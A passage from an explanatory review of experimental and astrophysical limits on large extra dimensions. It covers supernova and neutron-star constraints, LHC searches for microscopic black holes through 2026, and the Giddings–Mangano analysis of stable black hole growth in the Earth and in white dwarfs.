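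Hardy, Sokolov and Stubbs (2025), in *Stellar cooling limits on KK gravitons and dark dimensions*, added a process in which a negatively charged pion hits a proton and produces a neutron and a graviton. Pions are short-lived particles that should make up a few percent of the matter in the hot core. In these calculations, the pion process releases more energy than neutron collisions because it produces heavier gravitons, of which there are more kinds. They found that the lightest massive graviton must be heavier than 0.6 eV for two extra dimensions and 500 eV for three. These limits correspond to maximum radii of 0.33 micrometers and 0.4 nanometers, and to minimum M_D values of 38 and 3.7 TeV. If the lightest massive graviton had a mass of 0.6 eV, a core with a temperature of 30 MeV could still emit more than 10¹⁵ kinds of graviton.

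There are several reasons to treat the limits with caution. SN 1987A is the only supernova from which anyone has detected neutrinos. Observations fit a neutron star in its remains, but the explosion may have left something else, and the argument might not apply then. Simulations still leave out some of the physics of the explosion, including pions, so Hardy and colleagues had to estimate the number of pions. They compared three supernova models and based their main result on the one that gave the weakest limits.

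The limit on M_D is not very sensitive to these errors. With two extra dimensions, the emission rate is proportional to 1/M_D⁴, so if the calculated rate were ten times too high, the limit would fall only by a factor of 1.8, to 21 TeV. With three, it would fall to 2.4 TeV.

Hardy and colleagues also compared the brightness of five neutron stars, about 350,000 to 850,000 years old, with the brightness expected if gravitons had helped cool them. This test does not depend on supernova 1987A. But these stars are much colder than a newborn neutron star, so their brightness only requires M_D to be above 2.5 TeV for two extra dimensions and 0.07 TeV for three.

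### Gravitons trapped around neutron stars

Some gravitons from a supernova would move too slowly to escape the neutron star's gravity. Hannestad and Raffelt calculated that 18 percent would stay in orbit if there are two extra dimensions and 26 percent if there are three. A typical trapped graviton would have a mass of somewhat less than 100 MeV and take billions of years to decay into photons or other ordinary particles. A neutron star would therefore be surrounded by a cloud of these gravitons that emits gamma rays, and the radiation that hits the star would heat it.

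The low temperatures of old neutron stars also limit the size of extra dimensions. Hannestad and Raffelt used a pulsar that is about 17 million years old and has roughly a hundred-thousandth of the Sun's luminosity. *Supersymmetry, Large Extra Dimensions and the Gravitino Conjecture* gives the limits on the radius as 59 nanometers for two extra dimensions and 0.13 nanometers for three. These correspond to M_D limits of 90 and 7.3 TeV, well above those from cooling.

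However, the heating argument assumes that the gravitons can decay only into ordinary particles. This is true if the extra dimensions are perfectly regular, because a graviton's momentum in them is then conserved. If they are slightly irregular, a heavy graviton can decay into two lighter ones. Hardy and colleagues estimate that a 10 MeV graviton might do so within about five weeks. The rate of decay into photons is proportional to the cube of the graviton's mass, so the lighter gravitons would decay far more slowly and hardly heat the star.

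Anchordoqui, Antoniadis and Lüst rely on this exception in their proposal of two micrometer-sized dimensions. Nobody knows whether extra dimensions would be regular, so the heating limits hold only for some models. The limit from the supernova's energy loss does not have this weakness, because a graviton that leaves the core carries away its energy no matter how it later decays.

### One jet and missing momentum

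A graviton produced at the LHC would escape the detector, leaving some momentum unaccounted for. The colliding partons have almost no momentum at right angles to the beams, so the sideways momenta of everything they produce must add up to nearly zero. If a collision produces a quark or gluon and a graviton, the detector records a single jet of particles with nothing on the other side to balance it. Ordinary collisions can look the same, for example when a Z boson produced with a jet decays into two neutrinos, which also escape. Experimenters therefore calculate how many such events to expect from ordinary collisions and look for an excess.

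ATLAS and CMS, the collaborations that run the LHC's two general-purpose detectors, have both made this search. In *Search for new phenomena in events with an energetic jet* (2021), the ATLAS Collaboration analyzed 139 inverse femtobarns of data from 13 TeV collisions between 2015 and 2018. It selected events with at least one jet above 150 GeV, more than 200 GeV of missing momentum, and no electrons, muons, taus or photons. Its upper limits on the cross section of any new process range from 736 femtobarns to 0.3 femtobarns, depending on how much missing momentum the selection required.

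For two extra dimensions, Murata and colleagues give an ATLAS limit on M_D of 11.2 TeV, which corresponds to a radius of about 4 micrometers. Anchordoqui, Antoniadis and Lüst cite a CMS limit that is also about 11 TeV.

One can estimate the limits for more than two extra dimensions from the rate formula, Eⁿ/M_D²⁺ⁿ. If the partons in the most sensitive events have a combined energy of about 3 TeV, the ATLAS limit for two extra dimensions implies limits of roughly 9 TeV for three, 7 TeV for four and 6 TeV for five or six. These estimates leave out numerical factors that depend on n. With a combined energy of 2 or 4 TeV, the estimate for six extra dimensions becomes 4.7 or 6.7 TeV, respectively.

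The LHC also limits models in which particles are strings. Collisions near the string scale M_s should produce vibrating strings that decay into pairs of jets, or into a jet and a photon. Anchordoqui, Antoniadis and Lüst report that no such events have been seen, so M_s must exceed 8 TeV if strings interact weakly. String balls, tangled strings that might form at energies too low for black holes, would need still more energy than these vibrating strings.

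### Limits by number of dimensions

The table gives lower limits on M_D in TeV for flat extra dimensions of equal size. The torsion-balance column gives the 30-micrometer limit of Lee and colleagues, converted to M_D. The supernova column gives limits from Hardy and colleagues for two and three dimensions and from Hannestad and Raffelt for the rest. In the last column, the value for two dimensions is a published limit, and the others are the estimates above.

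| Extra dimensions (n) | Torsion balance | SN 1987A energy loss | Neutron-star heating (regular dimensions only) | One jet and missing momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340,000 | 1,300 | 5,200 | – |
| 2 | 4.0 | 38 | 90 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 3.7 | 7.3 | about 9 |
| 4 | below 0.001 | 0.4 | 1.4 | about 7 |
| 5 | below 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.4 | about 6 |
| 6 | below 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.2 | about 6 |

Torsion balances give useful limits only for one or two extra dimensions because, for a given M_D, the radius shrinks quickly as the number of extra dimensions, n, grows. With three extra dimensions and an M_D of 1 TeV, the radius is about 4 nanometers, more than ten thousand times smaller than the smallest gap between the disks.

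Limits from stars weaken more gradually as the number of extra dimensions increases. Each added dimension multiplies the rate of graviton production by about E/M_D. If M_D is 6 TeV, this factor is 1/200,000 for a supernova core at 30 MeV but about a half for a 3 TeV parton collision. Colliders therefore give the best limits when there are many extra dimensions. Hardy and colleagues write that stars give the strongest limits for both two and three extra dimensions, but the LHC limit for three now seems to be stronger.

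These limits largely rule out black holes at the LHC in flat models. With two extra dimensions, M_D is above the collider's full collision energy of 14 TeV, even if the supernova calculation is wrong by a factor of ten. With six, Meade and Randall's criterion for a thermal black hole requires a mass of 4.2 M_D, or about 25 TeV if M_D is 6 TeV, so the LHC could at most make quantum black holes.

### Why warped models escape

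The table does not apply to the Randall–Sundrum (RS) model with two branes, whose heavy gravitons would not measurably affect torsion balances or stars. A graviton with a mass of 1 TeV carries a force over only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ meters. In a supernova core at a temperature of 30 MeV, the probability that a single particle has that much energy is suppressed by a factor of about e^(−33,000).

In this model, a heavy graviton would interact strongly enough to decay inside the detector, so searches for missing momentum do not work well. Experimenters look instead for an excess of particle pairs, such as two photons, whose combined energy matches the graviton's mass.

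A model can avoid the limits from stars without strong warping if its lightest massive graviton has a mass well above the temperature of a supernova core, for example 1 GeV or more. The LHC could still produce many kinds of graviton in such a model. The limits from torsion balances and stars therefore mainly constrain how far the stronger gravity reaches. They constrain how strong gravity becomes in a collision only if the dimensions are assumed to be flat.

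### Black holes from cosmic neutrinos

Cosmic rays offer a more direct test, because they could make black holes in any model where gravity is strong enough at TeV energies, including warped models and those with many hidden particle species. Protons would rarely do so, because they interact so readily through the strong nuclear force that almost all of them collide in some ordinary way first. Neutrinos interact only through the weak force and gravity, so a large share of their collisions could make black holes.

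If a cosmic-ray neutrino made a black hole in the atmosphere, the hole's decay would start a shower of particles. Feng and Shapere, in *Black Hole Production by Cosmic Rays*, proposed looking for showers that travel almost horizontally. A horizontal path through the atmosphere crosses 36,000 grams of air per square centimeter, about 35 times as much as a vertical one. Protons that arrive at this angle produce showers high up and far away, which mostly die out before they reach the ground. A neutrino can cross most of the air before it collides, so a near-horizontal shower that starts close to the detector is a sign of a neutrino. *Experimental Signature for Black Hole Production in Neutrino Air Showers* adds that the hole's decay should produce about five times as much activity from strongly interacting particles as from leptons.

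Feng and Shapere predicted that if the LHC was going to produce large numbers of black holes, the Pierre Auger Observatory, a large array of detectors in Argentina, would first detect at least tens to hundreds of them. *Quest for Black Holes and Superstring Excitations in Cosmic Ray Data* reports one neutrino-like event in data from earlier detectors, where ordinary cosmic rays should have produced 1.72. This allows no more than about four black holes at 95 percent confidence. The paper describes the resulting limit for six extra dimensions as competitive with that from the Tevatron, then the most powerful collider.

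The number of horizontal air showers depends on both how many neutrinos arrive and how often they make black holes, and the number of neutrinos at the highest energies is uncertain. Neutrinos that pass through the Earth's crust could help separate the two effects. Some turn into tau particles, which leave the ground and decay in the air, producing showers. If neutrinos often made black holes, the rock would stop more of them before a tau could emerge. Black holes would therefore increase the horizontal showers and reduce those from the crust, whereas a larger neutrino flux would increase both.

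IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice, has recorded neutrinos with energies of about 10⁶ GeV. When a neutrino with that energy hits a proton at rest, the collision energy is 1.4 TeV. At 10⁷ GeV, it is 4.3 TeV. Making a 5 TeV black hole takes a neutrino energy of at least 1.3 × 10⁷ GeV, and usually much more, because the neutrino hits a single parton (a quark or gluon) that carries only part of the proton's energy. *Signatures of microscopic black holes and extra dimensions at future neutrino telescopes* (2019) considers how later instruments might recognize black holes made this way.

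Nobody has reported the many horizontal showers that Feng and Shapere predicted for a black-hole factory. For flat dimensions, this null result adds little to the collider limits. With six extra dimensions, raising M_D from 1 to 6 TeV makes the cross section for a black hole of a given mass about sixty times smaller, so a hundred expected black holes would become one or two. For warped models, the showers remain a useful check, but it depends on how many neutrinos reach the Earth with enough energy.

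## Searches for black holes at the LHC

Since 2010, the ATLAS and CMS collaborations have searched for black holes directly and found none. In the models they simulated, they have ruled out evaporating black holes with masses up to about 11 TeV, which is most of the energy of a collision. The searches are much less sensitive to black holes that do not evaporate, because these would leave little for a detector to record.

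### How a search works

An evaporating black hole should produce many energetic particles going in all directions, whereas most other violent collisions produce two jets, back to back. To distinguish black holes from these collisions, experimenters calculate S_T, the sum of the transverse momenta (momenta at right angles to the beams) of all the jets, electrons, muons and photons in an event, plus any missing momentum. They leave out momentum along the beams because proton fragments carry much of it down the beam pipe. A black hole of several TeV should produce an event with a high S_T and many of these jets and particles.

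Ordinary collisions occasionally do the same, and physicists cannot calculate precisely how often. They estimate the rate from the data, using a method from the first CMS search, *Search for Microscopic Black Hole Signatures at the Large Hadron Collider* (2010). In an ordinary event, the initial scattering of two partons largely determines S_T. If an outgoing parton then radiates another, one jet becomes two, but the new jets share the original momentum, so S_T hardly changes. The distribution of S_T should therefore have the same shape for events with two or three objects as for events with many.

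CMS measured the shape of the S_T distribution in events with two or three objects, where it expected few black holes. It then scaled this curve to match events with more objects at low S_T and looked for an excess of those events at high S_T.

The first search, by CMS, covered only 35 inverse picobarns of 7 TeV collisions, about a thousandth of the yearly amount that Giddings and Thomas had assumed. Even so, if the fundamental Planck scale M_D were 1.5 TeV, with six extra dimensions and a minimum black hole mass of 2.5 TeV, about 3,700 black holes should have passed the selection. CMS expected 241 events from known processes, give or take 45, and counted 203. It excluded black holes below 3.5 to 4.5 TeV, depending on the model, setting the first direct limits from any accelerator.

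More data at the same energy helped only a little. For *Search for microscopic black holes in pp collisions* (2012), CMS had about 130 times as much data, and the excluded masses rose to between 3.8 and 5.3 TeV. After the LHC's collision energy reached 8 TeV, the excluded masses rose to 5 or 6 TeV. *Searches for Extra Spatial Dimensions with the CMS Detector at the LHC* (2015) describes the searches at that point as "completely energy limited". High-energy partons are so scarce that only a higher collision energy makes much difference.

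### The 2026 CMS search

In its 2026 search, the CMS Collaboration analyzed 138 inverse femtobarns of 13 TeV collisions from 2016 to 2018. It added a requirement that events have a sphericity of at least 0.1, which made the search about 70 percent more sensitive on average. Sphericity measures how evenly the momentum is spread around the beams, from 0 if it all lies along one line to 1 if it is the same in every direction.

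For limits that do not depend on a particular model, CMS predicted the ordinary background by fitting 16 curves to the S_T distribution of three-object events between 2.5 and 5.2 TeV and extending them to higher values. The curves diverge there, which makes the prediction uncertain by about 50 percent.

To set limits on specific models, CMS used a new method that treats each event as a point in an abstract space, with coordinates calculated from the momenta of its objects. CMS trained a classifier on the distances between simulated events, so that events resembling black holes received high scores. It then used the low-scoring events in the real data to predict how many ordinary events would score high. CMS found no significant excess with either method.

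To turn this result into mass limits, CMS used two event generators, BlackMax and Charybdis2, which are programs that simulate collisions according to a model. Both start from the disk formula πr², but BlackMax multiplies it by a factor that depends on the number of extra dimensions. In the versions CMS used for its first search, BlackMax's rates were 1.36 times those of Charybdis2 for two extra dimensions and 1.78 times for six.

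A difference of this size hardly affects the mass limits, because the predicted rate falls steeply with mass. In the first search's simulations for six extra dimensions, raising the minimum mass from 4 to 4.5 TeV cut the rate by a factor of nine. A factor of 1.78 in the rate would therefore shift the limit by only about 0.13 TeV.

The 2026 search covers nine models of black holes in large, flat extra dimensions. CMS used BlackMax to simulate a hole that does not rotate, one that rotates, and one that rotates and loses energy and angular momentum to gravitons. It simulated the other six models with Charybdis2. Two of these are holes with and without rotation, one uses an alternative description of evaporation, one includes Yoshino and Rychkov's limits on the energy lost during formation, and two leave a remnant. One remnant is stable, and the other keeps evaporating until its temperature reaches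 M_D. CMS varied M_D from 2 to 9 TeV and used two, four and six extra dimensions.

CMS excluded semiclassical black holes with masses below a limit that ranges from 8.4 to 11.4 TeV, depending on the model and the number of dimensions. For non-rotating black holes with two extra dimensions, the limit is 11.0 TeV if M_D is 2 TeV and 10.4 TeV if M_D is 4 TeV. Limits are strongest for black holes that evaporate completely and weaker for models with graviton losses or remnants, because less of the energy is detectable.

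CMS also calculated how many extra dimensions the data still allow for a given M_D and minimum hole mass. The predicted rate increases with the number of dimensions, so the data exclude the higher numbers first. The table gives the results for two to six extra dimensions in the two BlackMax models without energy loss.

| M_D | Allowed if holes start at 9 TeV | Allowed if holes start at 10 TeV | Allowed if holes start at 11 TeV |
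|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TeV | none | none | none |
| 3 TeV | none | none | 2 or 3 |
| 4 TeV | none | none | 2 to 5 |
| 5 TeV | none | none | 2 to 6 |
| 6 or 7 TeV | none | 2 | 2 to 6 |
| 8 TeV | none | 2 or 3 | 2 to 6 |
| 9 TeV | – | 2 to 4 | 2 to 6 |

In a briefing for CMS, Iqbal writes that "for many scenarios" the data now rule out more than two extra dimensions. Each scenario is one combination of M_D and minimum black-hole mass, so the limit applies only to particular combinations. If M_D is above the collision energy, the search results are compatible with any number of extra dimensions.

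Much of the improvement in the limits since the previous CMS search, which used only the 2016 data, came from better knowledge of the proton. For non-rotating holes with four extra dimensions and an M_D of 4 TeV, the limit rose by about 1.4 TeV. CMS attributes 20 percent of this increase to additional data, 20 percent to better event selection and 60 percent, or more than 0.8 TeV, to newer parton distribution functions, which changed the predicted rate. To make an 11 TeV hole in a 13 TeV collision, two partons with equal shares would each need 85 percent of their proton's momentum. At such large shares, the predicted rate depends strongly on the choice of distribution functions, so a future revision could move the limits again.

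The same search excludes string balls with masses below 9.0 to 10.7 TeV, which CMS simulated for string scales of 1 to 4 TeV. Other LHC searches had already put the string scale above 8 TeV if strings interact weakly, so these limits mostly apply to models that were already disfavored.

### Quantum black holes

A black hole with a mass close to M_D would probably decay into two particles, too few for the CMS limits on specific models, which required at least four objects. ATLAS has therefore looked for a single energetic electron or muon on one side of the detector and a jet on the other. For example, two up quarks could form a black hole with an electric charge of 4/3, which could decay into an antiquark and a positively charged lepton. This decay would violate conservation of both baryon number and lepton number, which quantum black holes might allow.

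*Search for quantum black hole production in lepton+jet final states* (2023, published in a journal in 2024) reports an ATLAS search using 140 inverse femtobarns of 13 TeV data. The heaviest lepton–jet pair had a mass of 4.96 TeV, and the data agreed with the expected background. ATLAS excluded quantum black holes below 8.8 TeV for six flat extra dimensions and below 6.3 TeV for the Randall–Sundrum (RS) model. These limits come from a 2026 erratum, which corrected the original values of 9.2 and 6.8 TeV.

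ATLAS has since repeated the search at 13.6 TeV, in *Search for quantum black holes in lepton+jet final states using proton-proton collisions* (2026), using 164 inverse femtobarns of data from 2022 to 2024. With the extra 0.6 TeV, two partons with equal shares each need 77 percent of their proton's momentum to make a 10.5 TeV black hole, instead of 81 percent. The higher energy therefore raises the predicted rate about tenfold at that mass, but only doubles it at 6 TeV.

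Above 5 TeV, ATLAS expected about 1.5 ordinary events with an electron and 3.1 with a muon, and found one and three respectively. The heaviest had a mass of 5.5 TeV, whereas most of the simulated black holes would have appeared above 6 TeV. In the more sensitive electron channel, ATLAS excluded quantum black holes below 8.6 TeV for two flat extra dimensions, 9.1 TeV for four and 9.4 TeV for six, and below 7.2 TeV for the RS model.

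ATLAS assumed that black holes form with the full cross section πr² from M_D upward. Under that assumption, its result would require M_D to be above 9.4 TeV if there are six extra dimensions, whereas searches for missing momentum give a limit of only about 6 TeV. No theory predicts such an abrupt start to production, so the missing-momentum limit on M_D is more dependable. ATLAS gave its predicted signal no theoretical uncertainty because no established theory exists from which to calculate one.

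Quantum black holes could also decay into two jets, which are harder to distinguish from ordinary collisions. CMS looked for these decays in *Measurement of dijet angular distributions and search for beyond the standard model* (2026) by measuring the angles at which pairs of jets emerge. The data generally agree with the predictions, apart from small differences in shape for pairs with masses of 2.4 to 4.8 TeV and above 6 TeV. CMS used the measurement to set limits on quantum black holes and extra dimensions.

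### Models that the searches do not cover

Park (2011) objected in *Critical comment on the recent microscopic black hole search at the LHC* that the first CMS limits applied to black holes between 1.1 and 3 times M_D, while the event generators are valid only for much heavier ones. For such light black holes, corrections to general relativity could be as large as the main effect. CMS acknowledged the problem in its next search and described its limits on specific models as "indicative".

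The objection still applies. Under Meade and Randall's criterion, a black hole in a model with two extra dimensions is thermal only if its mass is at least 7.2 times M_D. If M_D is only 2 TeV, the minimum is 14.4 TeV, more than the energy of the collisions that CMS analyzed. With six extra dimensions and the same M_D, the minimum is 8.4 TeV, so the limits cover some black holes that should behave thermally. But searches for missing momentum have already ruled out an M_D this low in models with flat extra dimensions.

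The limits that CMS calls semiclassical therefore apply either to values of M_D that other evidence excludes or to objects too light for the simulated decay to be reliable. The limits on events with many energetic objects avoid this problem because they apply to anything that produces such events, and they are about four times stricter than those from the previous search.

Park's other objection was that some warped models predict far fewer black holes. If the up and down quarks are concentrated near the brane where gravity is weak, they hardly take part in strong gravity. Black holes then form mainly from gluons and bottom quarks, and decay mostly into top quarks, Higgs bosons and other particles affected by strong gravity. Park calculated a cross section well below 0.1 femtobarns for 7 TeV collisions. At that rate, the expected number of black holes in the first CMS data set would have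 been less than 0.01. The ATLAS limits for the RS model do not cover this version either, because they rely on collisions between light quarks.

Most of the searches also assume that the detector can detect most of what the hole decays into. Dimopoulos and Landsberg expected only about 5 percent of the energy to escape undetected, mainly as neutrinos. Gingrich pointed out that the loss could be much larger. A hole might emit many gravitons, and the recoil could push it off the brane, abruptly ending its visible radiation. He argued that such losses might make black holes difficult to detect conclusively even if the LHC made them.

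According to *Black Holes at LHC?*, an electrically charged, stable black-hole remnant would leave a distinctive track in the detector, from which physicists could measure its mass. A neutral one would show up as about a TeV of missing energy, alongside the particles that the hole emitted before it stopped evaporating. Simulations in *Black Hole Remnants at the LHC* (2012) suggest that the LHC's early data could test models with such remnants for a gravity scale of up to about 2 TeV.

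However, missing momentum may be a weaker sign of a remnant than expected. In the simulations from *Quantum Black Hole Decay with MadGraph* (2014), neutral remnants have less transverse momentum than usually assumed because they are heavy and move much more slowly than the other particles. Some of the decays could therefore be hard to distinguish from ordinary events. Both remnant models in the 2026 CMS search produce enough visible particles to pass its selection.

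A black hole that never evaporated, the case that matters for safety, would be far harder to find. If two partons merged into a stable, neutral hole, there would be no energetic decay products to detect. CMS recorded events for its 2026 search only if the transverse momenta of their jets added up to at least about 1 TeV, so it would normally have discarded such a collision. The hole would be noticeable only if one of the partons had radiated an energetic jet before merging. The event would then look like those in the ATLAS search for one jet and missing momentum. Using that search to set a limit on stable holes would require calculating how often a hole forms together with such a jet.

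Black holes that decay into hidden species would also leave a lot of missing momentum and usually fail the requirement of four objects. If Dvali and Redi are right that the lightest holes decay mainly into known particles, searches for two-particle decays could detect them even without extra dimensions. ATLAS and CMS have stated their black-hole limits for extra-dimensional models, so limits on hidden-species models would need a separate calculation.

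### The 2001 forecast and the remaining energy

The 2001 forecast of one black hole per second was for an M_D of about 1 TeV. At the rates Giddings and Thomas gave for six extra dimensions, 138 inverse femtobarns of 14 TeV collisions would have produced about 33 million black holes above 5 TeV and 1,400 above 10 TeV. The numbers would be somewhat lower at 13 TeV, but still far more than CMS would need to detect the black holes if they evaporated. With almost no background, three expected events are enough for an exclusion at 95 percent confidence.

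The null result contradicts the most favorable case in the forecast but not the reasoning behind it. Giddings and Thomas expected the LHC to produce no black holes if the Planck scale was above a few TeV, and the other limits now place it above that level for flat extra dimensions.

The LHC has little room left to discover black holes at higher masses. The strongest CMS limit, 11.4 TeV, is only 2.2 TeV below the highest collision energy in these searches, 13.6 TeV. Producing a 12 TeV black hole would require two partons that each carry about 88 percent of their proton's momentum. The ATLAS limit for quantum black holes with six extra dimensions is 4.2 TeV below the collision energy, but high-energy partons are so scarce that the upper part of that range is practically unreachable.

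CMS has not yet included the 13.6 TeV data in its search for many-object events, and the High-Luminosity LHC upgrade will later provide far more collisions. The additional data will probably raise the mass limits only slowly. In the case that CMS analyzed in detail, almost four times as much data raised the limit by about 0.3 TeV, so ten times as much might raise it by half a TeV. Running at the full design energy of 14 TeV would help more, since the last increase, from 13 to 13.6 TeV, raised the predicted rate of the heaviest holes about tenfold. But thermal black holes in flat models would still be far out of reach.

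## How fast a stable black hole would grow, and what old stars show

The LHC searches provide little evidence about black holes that never evaporate. Better evidence comes from cosmic rays, which have been striking the Earth and the stars at energies above the LHC's for billions of years. If these collisions made stable black holes that grew quickly, some of those bodies should no longer exist. In a 2008 paper, Giddings and Mangano calculated how quickly a stable black hole would grow inside the Earth, and which stars would have been destroyed if that growth were fast enough to threaten the Earth.

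### Cosmic rays and the problem of speed

A cosmic-ray proton needs an energy of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match an LHC collision when it hits a proton at rest. The *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* estimates that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays above this energy have struck the Earth since it formed. The LHC was expected to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two main detectors, so cosmic rays have already caused as many collisions as about 100,000 LHC programs on the Earth, and about a billion on the Sun.

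These numbers do not settle the matter, because holes made by cosmic rays, unlike some from the LHC, would all move at nearly the speed of light. When a fast proton hits one at rest, the hole has to carry the momentum onward. In units where c is 1, a hole of mass M has a momentum of at least

p ≈ M²/(2m_p),

where m_p is the mass of a proton. For a 14 TeV hole this is 10⁸ GeV, which corresponds to a Lorentz factor of about 7,500. The survival of a planet or star is therefore evidence about the LHC only if that body can stop a hole this fast.

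The Earth and the Sun can stop a black hole if it is electrically charged. The rate at which a fast charged particle loses energy in matter depends on its charge and speed, not on what it is made of, so Giddings and Mangano could use the measured values for muons. A hole with the charge of one proton loses about 1 GeV per meter inside the Earth, and several times more at the highest speeds. They found that the Earth stops such holes up to a mass of about 7 TeV, and that the dense core of the Sun stops them well beyond 100 TeV. Both bodies have survived for billions of years while stopping any such holes, which rules out danger from charged holes at the LHC.

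A smaller charge would also be enough to stop a black hole. Koch and colleagues calculated that a 1 TeV hole would stop in the Earth if its average charge were 0.4 of a proton's, and in the Sun if it were 0.04. They estimated that a hole that keeps swallowing charged particles would have an average charge of at least 0.16 of a proton's, even if it always lost the charge at the next step.

That leaves stable, neutral holes, which interact with matter only through gravity. Such a hole would collide about once on its way through the Earth, and even the Sun could not stop it.

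Most neutral holes from the LHC would also fly off into space, because the two colliding partons rarely have equal and opposite momenta. With eight dimensions in total, Giddings and Mangano estimated that the chance of the Earth trapping a hole is about 6 in 10,000 at 4 TeV and 2 in 100,000 at 10 TeV. For masses above about 7 TeV, they expected less than one trapped hole over the collider's lifetime. Even so, they assumed in their analysis that the Earth would trap at least one.

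### Growth inside atoms

A trapped hole grows at the rate

dM/dt = πr_c² ρv,

where ρ is the density of the surrounding matter, v is the hole's speed through it, and r_c is the capture radius, the distance within which the hole pulls in matter that it will later absorb. Everything depends on r_c, which can be far larger than the horizon radius. This is also what makes the calculation possible. At such distances the hole acts only as a source of gravity and a place where matter disappears, so its unknown interior hardly matters.

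At first the hole has to pull nuclei out of the atoms it passes. Electric forces hold a nucleus in place much as a spring would, with a restoring force proportional to its displacement. The hole captures the nucleus if its gravity exceeds this restoring force all the way along the nucleus's path toward it. With n extra dimensions, the resulting capture radius is proportional to

M^(1/(n+3)),

as long as it is smaller than the extra dimensions. With two extra dimensions, a hole must become 32 times heavier to double its capture radius. The radius starts out at around 10⁻¹⁴ meters in that case, about the size of a nucleus and some 100,000 times the horizon radius.

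To get the fastest possible growth, Giddings and Mangano assumed that the hole absorbs the whole of every nucleus it captures and never builds up enough charge to repel nuclei. They also assumed that it always moves at the Earth's escape velocity, since a slower hole would pass through less matter.

For M_D = 1 TeV, a hole's capture radius grows to the size of an atom, about 1 angstrom (Å, 10⁻¹⁰ meters), in 75 minutes if there are six total dimensions and in about 10,000 years if there are seven. With eight, the extra dimensions are smaller than an atom. The capture radius takes about 5 million years to reach their size, and beyond that the hole pulls in matter only through ordinary gravity, so growing the rest of the way to 1 Å takes about 300 billion years. With eleven, the capture radius reaches the size of the extra dimensions in five years because they are so small, but the remaining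 growth also takes about 300 billion years.

### Bondi accretion

Once the capture radius is larger than an atom, many atoms fall in together, and the matter behaves like a fluid draining into a sink. Hermann Bondi, Fred Hoyle and Raymond Lyttleton developed the theory of this process for stars and gas clouds between 1939 and 1952. Pressure pushes back against the flow, and the hole wins only within a certain distance, the Bondi radius. In ordinary gravity this is

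R_B = GM/(2c_s²),

where c_s is the speed of sound in the fluid, about 5 kilometers per second in the Earth. The growth rate is

dM/dt = πλ R_B² ρc_s,

where λ is a number between 4 and 18 that depends on how compressible the fluid is. Giddings and Mangano derived the corresponding formulas for higher dimensions. Rock and solid iron would resist the flow more than a fluid does, so treating the Earth as a fluid again overestimates the speed of growth.

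In ordinary gravity the Bondi radius is proportional to the mass, so the growth rate is proportional to the mass squared. A hole that is twice as heavy therefore doubles in half the time, and nearly all the growth time passes while the hole is light. A hole with a Bondi radius of 1 Å weighs about 100,000 tonnes and needs roughly 300 billion years to double. A billion-tonne hole would need at least 47 million years to consume the Earth.

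Extra dimensions speed this up by carrying the hole through its slow early stage. Inside the crossover radius R_C, the steeper force law lets a light hole pull in matter from much farther away than Newton's law would. By the time the hole's reach extends to R_C and Newton's law takes over, the hole is already heavy. The larger R_C is, the heavier the hole at that point and the less time remains. If R_C is larger than an atom, Giddings and Mangano's formulas for the Earth reduce to roughly

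t ≈ 6 billion years × (200 Å / R_C).

Half of this is the time the hole spends near the crossover, and the other half is the Newtonian growth afterward.

### How the number of dimensions affects the outcome

The table gives the shortest growth times in the Earth for M_D = 1 TeV. The crossover radii for six or more dimensions come from Giddings and Mangano's formula for flat dimensions. The five-dimensional case is a warped model whose crossover radius they set to about the largest value that experiments then allowed.

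| Total dimensions (D) | Crossover radius | Shortest growth time in the Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (warped) | 0.2 mm | 600,000 years |
| 6 | 2.6 mm | 60,000 years |
| 7 | 200 Å | 6.4 billion years |
| 8 or more | less than 1 Å | 300 billion years |

The Sun should last about another five billion years, so a hole would grow too slowly to matter if the crossover radius is below about 200 Å. Eight or more dimensions leave a wide safety margin, since even after 300 billion years the hole would be taking in mass at a rate equivalent to about 300 kilowatts. Growth would be fast enough to be a concern in six dimensions, or in five with the right warping, although a warped model reaches such a large crossover only with fine tuning. In the usual five-dimensional Randall–Sundrum model, the crossover is a few times 10⁻¹⁸ meters, so the hole would grow too slowly to matter.

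Seven dimensions are a borderline case when M_D is 1 TeV, but a higher M_D puts them clearly in the slow class. For three flat extra dimensions, the crossover radius is proportional to M_D^(−5/3), so the growth time is proportional to M_D^(5/3). Raising M_D from 1 to 5 TeV multiplies the growth time by 5^(5/3), or 14.6, from 6.4 billion to 94 billion years.

| M_D, seven dimensions | Crossover radius | Shortest growth time in the Earth |
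|---|---|---|
| 1 TeV | 200 Å | 6.4 billion years |
| 2 TeV | 62 Å | 20 billion years |
| 3 TeV | 31 Å | 40 billion years |
| 4 TeV | 19 Å | 65 billion years |
| 5 TeV | 13 Å | 94 billion years |

Collider searches have since pushed M_D for three flat extra dimensions to around 9 TeV, where the same scaling gives about 250 billion years.

### White dwarfs as a test

For the fast cases, Giddings and Mangano used white dwarfs, the burned-out cores of stars like the Sun, which pack roughly the Sun's mass into a ball the size of the Earth. To use them as evidence, they had to show that cosmic rays would make black holes there, that the star would stop the holes, and that the holes would destroy the star well within its known age. They therefore reversed their earlier choices and assumed the fewest holes and the slowest growth.

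The number of holes depends heavily on what cosmic rays are made of. An iron nucleus shares its energy among 56 protons and neutrons, so each hits with much less energy than a single proton would. Measurements pointed to a mixture of light and heavy nuclei, but Giddings and Mangano also considered pure iron as the worst case. They counted only collisions with impact parameters below half the horizon radius, which cuts the cross section to a quarter of πr². A white dwarf would still produce 21,000 holes of at least 14 TeV per million years in six dimensions and 38,000 in seven. If the cosmic rays were all protons, the numbers would be about 280 times higher.

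The test works only if the white dwarf's magnetic field is below a few hundred thousand gauss, which is weak for such a star. In a stronger field, charged cosmic rays radiate away their energy before they reach the surface.

A neutral hole must pass through an enormous amount of matter before it stops. It loses some speed by scattering particles with its gravity, but it slows mostly by absorbing matter that was at rest. Its momentum stays about the same while its mass grows, by a factor of tens of thousands for the fastest holes. The table compares the matter needed to stop a hole with the matter along the diameter of a white dwarf, in billions of tonnes per square centimeter. The figure for the Earth is only about 0.00001.

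| Total dimensions | To stop a 7 TeV hole | To stop a 14 TeV hole |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 6.5 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 20 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 40 |

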